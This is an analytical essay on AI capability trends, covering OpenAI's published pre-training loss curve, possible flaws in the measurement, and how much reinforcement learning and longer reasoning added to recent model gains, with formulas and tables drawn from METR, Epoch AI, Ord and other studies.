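From GPT-4 to o3, a little over two years, the loss fell by about 0.01. The loss of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released at the end of 2025, was still close to GPT-4's. If "stalled" means that the base models behind OpenAI's main products had stopped getting much better at prediction, then pre-training at OpenAI did stall for almost three years. Raschka reads the series as support for his earlier claim that pre-training was not plateauing. The 2026 results support him, but the results from the period when he first made the claim look like a plateau.

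OpenAI's loss may have stayed flat because the company reused a base model, not because it tried to lower the loss and failed. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses within about 0.002 of one another, as one would expect if OpenAI applied new post-training to the same base model or to nearly identical ones. According to IT之家, Kaplan also found almost no difference in loss between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. If a developer reuses its base model, the loss will stay flat whether or not the developer could have trained a better one.

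Reaching the same loss with a model that is cheaper to run is also progress in pre-training, but a chart of loss against date doesn't show it. GPT-4o had about the same loss as GPT-4, but OpenAI sold it for far less, which suggests that it needed much less computation per token.

GPT-4.5 is the one clear case in those years of OpenAI trying a much larger training run. Its loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, so the extra compute still helped. But the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had been about 0.08, more than twice as large. These numbers fit The Information's description of Orion as a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the previous one.

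### A new pace or a backlog

METR analysed the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), two days after OpenAI published it. The researchers fitted two straight lines to the losses, joined at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the steeper line does not depend on it.

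One year at the new pace brings as much progress as seven at the old one. But the steep line covers only about nine months, so any estimate from it is fragile. It could also reflect a single large improvement that arrived in stages rather than a lasting change of pace.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argued for the single improvement using public information. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Many people also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training during those two years. Once the company fixed its problems, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing capacity at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a developer's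 largest training runs last three to four months, so there was time for one more large run or a few overlapping ones.

gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. That seems fair. It needs no new phenomenon, and it fits OpenAI's own view that the fall came mostly from long-term research and investment in compute. The company adds that AI systems have already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

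Part of the acceleration also comes from which models OpenAI chose to keep selling. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which was released more than a year earlier. So the first part of the drop in loss in 2026 only returned OpenAI's main products to a level the company had already reached with GPT-4.5 and then abandoned, though presumably it now costs much less to reach.

One way to correct for this is to count only models that set a new record. The record fell from about 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.876 in February 2025, or about 0.017 a year. If the 0.76 model dates from around September 2026, as gw's timeline implies, the record has since fallen by about 0.073 a year. By this measure, the recent decline is about four times as fast as the earlier one, rather than seven.

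When OpenAI would reach the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, depends heavily on whether the steep rate reflects a backlog or a new pace. At METR's steep rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months, early in 2027. If the steep year instead reflects a backlog from the flat years, the average since GPT-4, about 0.043 a year, is the better guide, and the same distance would take roughly a year and a half to two years. The unreleased model at the end of OpenAI's chart is already below GPT-6.2 Astra, which slightly favours the earlier date.

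Loss has been falling faster, but capability indices have not shown an equally sharp change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a note in which METR researchers suggest that this may be because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which a test of next-token prediction does not measure. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

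### Evidence from Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three then unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on the market, on Anthropic's overall measure of capability.

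The two companies' losses cannot be compared directly. Kaplan warns that each developer uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

The shapes are still useful because two companies with separate staff, training data and test sets both recorded large falls in loss in 2026. A fault in OpenAI's test set could not have lowered Anthropic's losses. This is the best available evidence that the improvement is real, but both companies measured their own models, and independent measurements would be stronger evidence.

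A third kind of evidence comes from Microsoft's AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, who announced that MAI-2 Base, a Microsoft base model, had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. The two companies use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so this figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Suleyman put MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

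A Microsoft model reached a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's own code, well below GPT-4.5's. This makes it less likely that low losses on this test are peculiar to OpenAI's models, which helps address the worry that those models only look better because their training data increasingly resembled that code. However, Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, so its model is not a fully independent case, and one model cannot establish a trend.

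### What could be wrong with the measurement

Ord's suspicion that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement could be right in several ways, some more serious than others.

OpenAI describes the test set as small, but the resulting random error is probably not a big problem. Suppose the set had only 100,000 tokens, and the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the average loss would be 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. Tokens in real code are not independent, so the true error would be larger. But every model is tested on the same text, so a difficult passage raises the loss for all of them and largely cancels out when they are compared. An error of this size could easily hide the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but could not produce a fall from 0.91 to 0.76.

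It matters more that the test set consists of code. Developers have worked hard on programming ability, and they routinely decide how much code to include in pre-training. Raising the share of code usually lowers the loss on code, but may bring little or no improvement on history or medicine. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem. It says that performance on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, and that testing old and new models together on general text would still be informative. Pachocki reported the code figures because OpenAI relies on them most today.

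OpenAI's engineers now use the company's models to write software, so some of the test code may have come from those models. Later models with similar training might then predict it unusually well. This is speculation, but OpenAI could rule it out by reporting the loss separately for code written before such tools existed.

OpenAI also changed tokenizers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o and its successors use o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large. Some readers of the chart worry that OpenAI did not correct for this. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. If two models predict a file equally well but the newer tokenizer splits it into 5 per cent fewer tokens, the same total loss is averaged over fewer tokens, and a loss of 0.91 becomes about 0.96.

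An uncorrected tokenizer change would make the newer models look worse than they are. GPT-4o might then be a bigger improvement on GPT-4 than the chart suggests, and the tokenizer change would account for part of the plateau. It could not explain the fall in loss in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in a way that lowered the loss.

Suleyman suggested that developers report bits per byte instead, which avoids the problem:

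bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A file has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer a developer uses. If the average token in the test set were four bytes long, Microsoft's 0.819 would correspond to about 0.30 bits per byte.

Changes in training can also distort the loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A very capable model could do without the letter Z, but if it gave zero probability to every token containing one, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. More realistically, a developer might start training its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and the usual loss would no longer measure what they were trained to do.

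Larsen and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit development by loss, so they are concerned with developers that want to appear weaker than they are, and all their examples make a strong model look bad. Explaining away the 2026 fall would require a distortion that makes models look better than they are. The most plausible one is that training data has become more like the test data. That could account for some of OpenAI's fall, but it is harder to believe that it accounts for nearly all of it, given what Anthropic and Microsoft found.

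### How the unknown floor changes the picture

Even if the losses are accurate, they don't show how much room is left, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's codebase. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, but that minimum is above zero because code contains names, comments and design decisions that no model could guess with certainty.

The share of removable loss that has already been eliminated depends heavily on the floor. If the floor were 0.50, a better model could have removed 0.41 of GPT-4's loss of 0.91, and the fall to 0.76 would have removed 37 per cent of that. If the floor were 0.65, only 0.26 would have been removable, and the same fall would have removed 58 per cent of it.

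The difference is much larger when measured by the compute needed for the next step. In the Chinchilla formula, multiplying compute by ten removes about 29 per cent of the reducible loss, and multiplying it by a hundred removes about half. The formula's constants come from smaller models trained mostly on web text and books, so they are only a rough guide for code.

| Hypothetical floor | Removable loss at 0.91 | Removable loss at 0.76 | Share already removed | Share of the rest to remove to reach 0.70 | Compute needed, other things equal |
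|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 37% | 23% | about 6 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 58% | 55% | nearly 200 times |

Reaching the top of Pachocki's range would take one ordinary increase in compute if the lower floor is correct, but an enormous increase, much better methods, or both if the higher one is. The published losses are consistent with either floor. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, so OpenAI may at some point see its loss curve flatten without knowing whether its methods have reached their limit or there is nothing left to learn from the text.

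GPT-4.5 does worse on the same calculation. A tenfold increase in compute should have removed about 29 per cent of GPT-4's removable loss. The loss actually fell from 0.91 to 0.876, which is 8 per cent of the removable loss if the floor is 0.50 and 13 per cent if the floor is 0.65. The floor can't be above about 0.76, because a model has already reached that loss, and even with a floor that high the share would be only 23 per cent.

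So GPT-4.5 seems to have fallen short of the scaling law as well as people's hopes. The law may still hold, because the estimate of ten times the compute may be too high, OpenAI may have divided the compute badly between model size and data, or the model may have improved more on general text than on code. Ord's explanation, that the extra data was of poorer quality, would also fit. Later models reached losses well below 0.876, which is evidence against a permanent limit but doesn't show that GPT-4.5's recipe would have reached them with more processors.

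### The measurement that would settle it

The most useful missing number is the training compute used to reach each loss. A good version of the chart that Raschka asked for would include it and hold the training method fixed along each line. OpenAI could train a few models of increasing size with its 2024 method and a few with its 2026 method, then plot loss against compute for each set. It probably has much of this data already, because developers routinely train small models to predict how a large one will perform.

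If the 2026 line is lower but has the same slope, better methods have reduced the loss reached with any given amount of compute, while adding compute brings the same proportional returns as before. A steeper line would mean that adding compute now brings larger returns. If the line flattens for the largest models, pre-training is approaching a limit under current methods, even if loss fell sharply in 2026.

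The test text should be new, varied and unavailable to the developers during training, and results should be reported in bits per byte. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for all the frontier companies. Separate sections for code, scientific writing and ordinary prose would also show whether the recent improvement extends beyond programming.

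Without that experiment, the next few base models will provide a cruder test. According to gw, OpenAI has used up most of its backlog, so the fall in loss should slow during 2027. If the loss keeps dropping by around 0.15 a year after that, a backlog will no longer be a good explanation.

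## How much of the recent gains came from post-training and longer reasoning

Frontier models began improving faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best ECI score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, of about 40 per cent, in October 2024. The loss of OpenAI's base models barely changed over those months, so most of OpenAI's progress must have come from something the loss doesn't measure.

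Techniques applied after pre-training were already producing large gains by 2023, when Davidson and colleagues surveyed five ways to improve a pre-trained model: giving it tools, prompting it better, running it inside a program that organises its work, choosing among several of its answers, and fine-tuning it on better data. On relevant benchmarks, these techniques typically improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would have. Their one-off cost was always less than a tenth of the cost of pre-training, and often less than a thousandth. Most added nothing to the cost of each answer, but a few multiplied it by up to about 100.

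Reasoning models are closer to those expensive exceptions. They went through extra training and also write much longer answers, so either could explain their higher scores.

### Models with nearly the same loss

Kaplan points out that RL doesn't affect the loss, because developers measure it before RL begins. Two models with the same loss but different scores therefore make a natural experiment. IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures comparing several models' losses with their scores on AECI, an index Anthropic built by adapting Epoch AI's code and adding hundreds of benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks are internal, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public scores.

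| Comparison | Loss | AECI | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | about 0.904 for both | 127 to 142.5 | RL for reasoning, much longer answers |
| o1 to o3 | 0.904 to 0.902 | 142.5 to 149 | More RL, possibly a different base model |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.904 to 0.876 | 127 to 137 | Much larger pre-training run, probably newer post-training |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6 | almost equal | 130 to 133 | Some retraining, no extended thinking in either |
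| Claude 3.6 Sonnet to 3.7 | almost equal | 133 to 140 | RL for reasoning, optional extended thinking |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, while GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pre-training run, gained 10. At GPT-4.5's ratio of points gained to fall in loss, a model without o3's reasoning training would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3. OpenAI did not release a model with a loss that low until 2026. This estimate is crude because it relies on a straight line through two models, but it gives some idea of how much pre-training progress the reasoning models replaced.

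The comparisons rule out the explanation that o1 beat GPT-4o because its base model was better at predicting OpenAI's code, but they leave several others open. Equal losses don't prove that two products share a base model, and Epoch AI thinks it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o. Two base models could also reach the same loss on code and still differ in the chemistry they have learned or in how much they improve with RL. Adding worked solutions during mid-training might make the later RL much more effective while hardly changing the loss on ordinary code.

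The size of the gain also depends on what the index contains. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark it tracks and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. On most of the others, the reasoning models did better by more than 5 percentage points. They improved a lot at competition mathematics and very little at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, and RL works best on these. An index made mostly of such questions will show a larger gain from RL than a user who wants help with an essay would notice.

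The score rose by 3 points between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which had extended thinking. This is the only row with a nearly constant loss that involves no long reasoning. In the others, both the model's training and the length of its answers could have changed.

### Better answers or longer ones

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer reasoning. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called 3.6) with reasoning training added. Because users can turn off 3.7's extended thinking, its score with thinking off should show what the training achieved alone.

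Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to earlier models' scores against their training compute, then used it to estimate compute-equivalent gains. With extended thinking on, the gain was about tenfold, with a range of 1 to 100. Roughly half of this gain remained with thinking off. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, this means training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of about 3.2.

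Ho and Berg acknowledged a flaw in this estimate. Even with extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the half of the gain that they credited to training came from longer answers.

Two months later, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* corrected for this by comparing the same two models at equal length. Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's score on a benchmark against the number of tokens it wrote at several settings. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points fell roughly on a straight line, so each doubling of the length added about the same number of percentage points. He used the line to estimate what 3.7 Sonnet would score if it wrote only as much as the older model. The difference between that estimate and the older model's actual score is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the increase,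 up to 3.7 Sonnet's score at the longest setting, is the gain from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

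On MATH level 5, the longest reasoning was up to 30 times as long as the older model's answers. That is nearly five doublings for a gain of 28 points, or a little under 6 points per doubling, which is about as much as RL had added in total at equal length.

Ord qualifies the most extreme of these figures. A score can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent, so the line must bend somewhere, and an S-shaped curve probably suits Mock AIME better. He reports that the gain at equal length stays substantially smaller whichever S-shaped curve he fits. He also had to assume, as Ho and Berg did, that 3.7 Sonnet started from the October model. If Anthropic had improved the base model in between, pre-training would account for some of the gain at equal length, and RL's share would be even smaller. The nearly equal losses that Kaplan published a year later make the assumption more plausible.

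The October model that Ord calls the base model was a finished assistant that Anthropic had already post-trained. His split therefore covers only what reasoning training added, and leaves out the earlier fine-tuning and RL that had turned a text predictor into something that answers questions.

Ord's split shows that most of the gain, 82 per cent, requires extra computation for every answer. That share still depends on RL, since the long answers help only because RL taught the model to use them, as Ord himself says. The split lacks a measurement of how the October model would have done with 30 times as many tokens, for instance by answering repeatedly and taking the most common result. If it would have gained nothing, then all 28 points required both the training and the length, and can't be credited to either alone.

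### How long the extra cost lasts

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that extra RL compute yields much less improvement than extra inference compute, and so expects inference costs to keep growing. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL's gains come largely through longer outputs, but adds that RL also lets models do tasks that no amount of inference compute would have made possible before. Its main objection is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

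In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell less than the token count, by a factor of about 3 in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the fastest of those rates, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

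Better chips and more efficient software account for some of the fall in cost. Developers also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and use distillation to train small models on the reasoning of large ones. Epoch AI concedes that distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the true cost may be falling more slowly. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well they are trained.

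In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used a large collection of benchmark prices to show that the price of a given level of performance had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had been possible only with more expensive models. Someone who always wants the best model may therefore see no saving.

Distillation also makes it harder to distinguish gains due to longer reasoning from gains at equal length. A model trained on its predecessor's worked solutions may solve in a few lines a problem that took the predecessor a very long search. Ord's method would have attributed the gain to longer reasoning in the older model, but would count it as a gain at equal length in the newer one. His figures cover only one pair of models from one company at the start of the reasoning era, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

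Ord agrees that a comparison between successive generations of reasoning models would be more informative. Outsiders can't easily make one, because a new public model may differ from its predecessor in base model, data and RL at once. Crediting the whole improvement to RL would then overstate RL's effect.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that a model may use more tokens simply because it is doing a larger task. People also take longer over larger tasks, so the useful measure is the model's cost as a fraction of a person's. Suppose a person charges $50 an hour. If one model does a one-hour task for $5 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $50, the cost has risen tenfold but is still a tenth of the person's. If the successor needed $400, it would cost 80% as much as the person, which is much closer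 to the point where hiring someone makes more sense.

The Redwood post suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of the cheaper kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is an informed guess, since the post's charts use invented data. A commenter proposed checking whether the cost of METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. The objection is weak against Ord's three benchmarks, where the questions stayed the same size and the model still wrote up to 30 times as much. It is stronger against extending his result to software projects that earlier models could not finish at any price.

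### What post-training can reach from a given base model

Ord held the base model roughly fixed and varied answer length. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead studied how well models with a given amount of pre-training can score after post-training. They combined scores for about 5,000 open models with scores for more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves, released between 2022 and 2026. Many of these share a base model, so the spread of scores at one level of compute shows how much further some developers got than others from similar starting points.

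Taking the best score at each level would have given too much weight to freak results. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the score that 98 per cent of models with that much pre-training compute do not exceed. They described this attainable score with an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the pre-training compute, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The curve starts at y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L, and *a* and β determine where it rises and how steeply.

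The study tested whether the limit moved over time by fitting the curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. If the limit had not moved, about 2 per cent of the newer models should have scored above the old curve.

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the limit move? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% | Somewhat, in the earliest comparison |
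| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 70% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 56% | Little |
| MATH level 5 | 54% | Yes |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% | Little |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 42% | Little |

The newly evaluated models, which run to March 2026, gave similar results. The old curves still held for the best of them. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the limit rose mostly for models with the most pre-training compute.

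The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose procedure Zhang and colleagues followed, scores the four stable benchmarks by checking which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability. The model writes out a solution only for MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks where the limit moved. The stable results therefore show that post-training did little for answers given without written reasoning, which fits the small gains Ord reports at equal length. They don't show that two years of better post-training did nothing for science or general reasoning, and they don't contradict the 15 points that longer reasoning added on GPQA Diamond.

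Leaked test questions could also have inflated the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the AIME 2025 competition did better on it than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. Across 90 models, they found a small advantage, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Modest contamination remains possible, and the check would not detect inflation that affected both tests.

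Base models already scored close to the attainable level on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so post-training could improve mathematics a lot but knowledge only a little. A separate fit by model size shows the same contrast. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH level 5, but only from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

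Small models can now be trained with a lot of compute, which helps explain how they improved so much in mathematics even though the limit moved mostly at high compute. By the 6*ND* rule, pre-training the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, 50% more than Chinchilla, which has ten times as many parameters. Some of the improvement that looks like post-training making up for small size therefore comes from additional pre-training.

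### How far the stages multiply each other

Pre-training and post-training compete for a developer's money, but they can make each other more valuable. In the simplest case, post-training has the same compute-equivalent gain on every base model, so a technique worth a tenfold increase in compute and a base model trained with ten times the compute would together equal a hundredfold increase. If the gain shrank as base models improved, the two stages would partly replace each other, whereas if it grew, each advance in pre-training would make post-training more productive.

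In mathematics, extra pre-training appears to give models potential that their scores before post-training don't always show. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute sometimes scored lower than those with less, while the score attainable after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. This fits the claim in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the later stages of training elicit latent abilities. The estimated effect of model size on the attainable MATH score also roughly tripled between the earliest and latest models, from 0.25 to 0.76 on a log-odds scale. Some of that increase may reflect who trained the models, however, because large models often come from the developers with the best data and the most money for RL.

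The multiplier for knowledge seems to be close to one. A model that never learned an obscure fact can't recover it by reasoning for longer, though it can look it up with a search tool. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro even after post-training. A developer that put all its new money into RL would probably see its mathematics scores keep rising for a while and its knowledge scores stay flat.

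Some evidence from 2026 does not fit the multiplying view well. The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply when the company already had mature methods for RL and long reasoning, so under this view capability should have risen unusually fast, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index may miss gains on problems harder than its benchmarks, such as the open mathematical questions that OpenAI's models began to solve. RL methods designed for the old base models may also have worked poorly on the new ones. If neither explanation is right, lowering the loss improves a model that already reasons well by less than the results from mathematics suggest.

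## How far reinforcement learning can scale

The gains from RL in 2024 and 2025 came from scaling up very small compute budgets, so they are a poor guide to how much the next hundredfold increase would help. Researchers have since fitted curves to RL training runs, as they did earlier for pre-training, and tested whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model could not.

### One training step

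Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a fairly typical setup for mathematics. At each step, the model gets 48 problems and writes 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts in all. An automatic checker gives each attempt a score of 1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the model's other attempts at the same problem:

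advantage = score of the attempt − average score of all 16 attempts

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is then −0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make every token in the correct attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. Most versions also rescale the advantages and limit how much one step can change the model. The updated model then attempts the next 48 problems.

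If all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. So RL of this kind works only on problems that the model sometimes solves. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 15 per cent chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 1.6 per cent, and the developer has to run many failed attempts before the model learns anything.

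### A curve with a ceiling

A success rate can't go above 100 per cent, so Khatri and colleagues describe RL with an S-shaped curve instead of the power law used for pre-training loss:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the expected success rate after RL compute C, measured in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

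A hypothetical model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 0.45 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.573 after 100,000 and 0.597 after 1,000,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 0.123, and the second adds only 0.024.

A better training method could lower this curve's midpoint or raise its ceiling. Halving the midpoint would raise the result at 100,000 hours from 0.573 to 0.586. Raising the ceiling to 0.65 instead would bring the result to 0.618, which the old method could not reach with any amount of compute. Estimating how much room RL has left therefore requires distinguishing improvements that raise the ceiling from those that only get the model there faster.

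The team, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how far reinforcement learning can scale. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, mainly on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and held back 1,000 of the problems to measure progress. They compared individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe they call ScaleRL. They then removed the choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each.

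The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off at about 0.65. However, the model had already made about 93 per cent of its total gain by the halfway point, according to the fitted curve, so the second half mostly tested whether progress would stay slow. That was still worth testing because a power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0.

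| ScaleRL run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness B | Fitted ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so the differences in this table are probably real. A short comparison could easily have led a developer to choose the recipe with the lower ceiling. After 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made about 93 per cent of its eventual gain, while the run with longer answers had made about 44 per cent.

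In the early comparisons, a different formula for turning advantages into parameter updates also raised the ceiling. So did higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision mattered because the software that wrote the attempts and the software that trained on them had been assigning slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and RL is very sensitive to such mismatches. Other choices, such as how to rescale the advantages or average over attempts, mainly affected speed.

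However, when Khatri and colleagues removed the choices from the finished recipe one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed, even when they removed the extra precision. Some of the low ceilings in the early runs probably came from unstable training that any of several fixes could correct. If so, a model may stop improving because of a problem in its training software rather than because it has reached the limit of what RL can do for it.

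Scout, the larger model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute, and its fitted ceiling was higher. This is what we would expect from Pachocki's view that a better base model gives RL more to bring out. But the comparison covers only two models, and they differ in design as well as size.

### How much to trust a fitted ceiling

An S-shaped curve is almost straight in the middle when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In the invented example, the success rates at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, so a researcher could fit a straight line that adds 0.05 with every doubling. The line's predictions stay close to the curve's for a while, then rise above them as the curve levels off.

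| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 80,000 | 0.567 | 0.60 |
| 160,000 | 0.582 | 0.65 |

Noise would easily hide the difference at 40,000 hours. Someone with data only up to that point could honestly report either a ceiling of 0.60 or steady progress with no sign of a ceiling.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming, and found that both kinds of curve fitted its benchmark scores almost perfectly. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

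The fitted ceilings were also unstable. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ceiling was 0.485 when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in training steps, although the scores were the same. For the mathematics run on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the ceiling was exactly 1, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. Cheng and colleagues warn that these ceilings do not establish long-run performance.

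Khatri and colleagues have a better case for their ceiling, because their largest run continued to about nine times its midpoint. But their formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and they used additional compute for more passes over the same problems. Their plateau is therefore good evidence that one model had learned most of what it could from one collection of problems with one recipe, but frontier developers change all three every few months. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported straight-line gains in training scores for Muse Spark, a commercial model released in 2026. Those gains suggest that the run had not reached a plateau, but they don't show how far away one was.

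### What RL compute buys compared with longer answers

Ord used two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. They plot the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, against RL compute in one chart and inference compute in the other. Accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times the RL compute, and from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times the inference compute.

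Ord reads the RL line as half as steep as the inference line. Because the compute scale is logarithmic, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the RL compute. Ten times the RL compute gives about the same gain as three times the inference compute, since √10 is about 3.2. These figures are sensitive to small errors in reading the chart, and the rounded percentages alone would give about 4,300 instead of 10,000.

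Two later comparisons are roughly consistent with Ord's claim. Over the training of o1 and o3, RL compute rose by a factor of 10,000 and accuracy on a version of AIME went from about 26 to 88 per cent. o3 had about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, which would fit the pattern if it had ten times o3's RL compute, as Ord had to assume.

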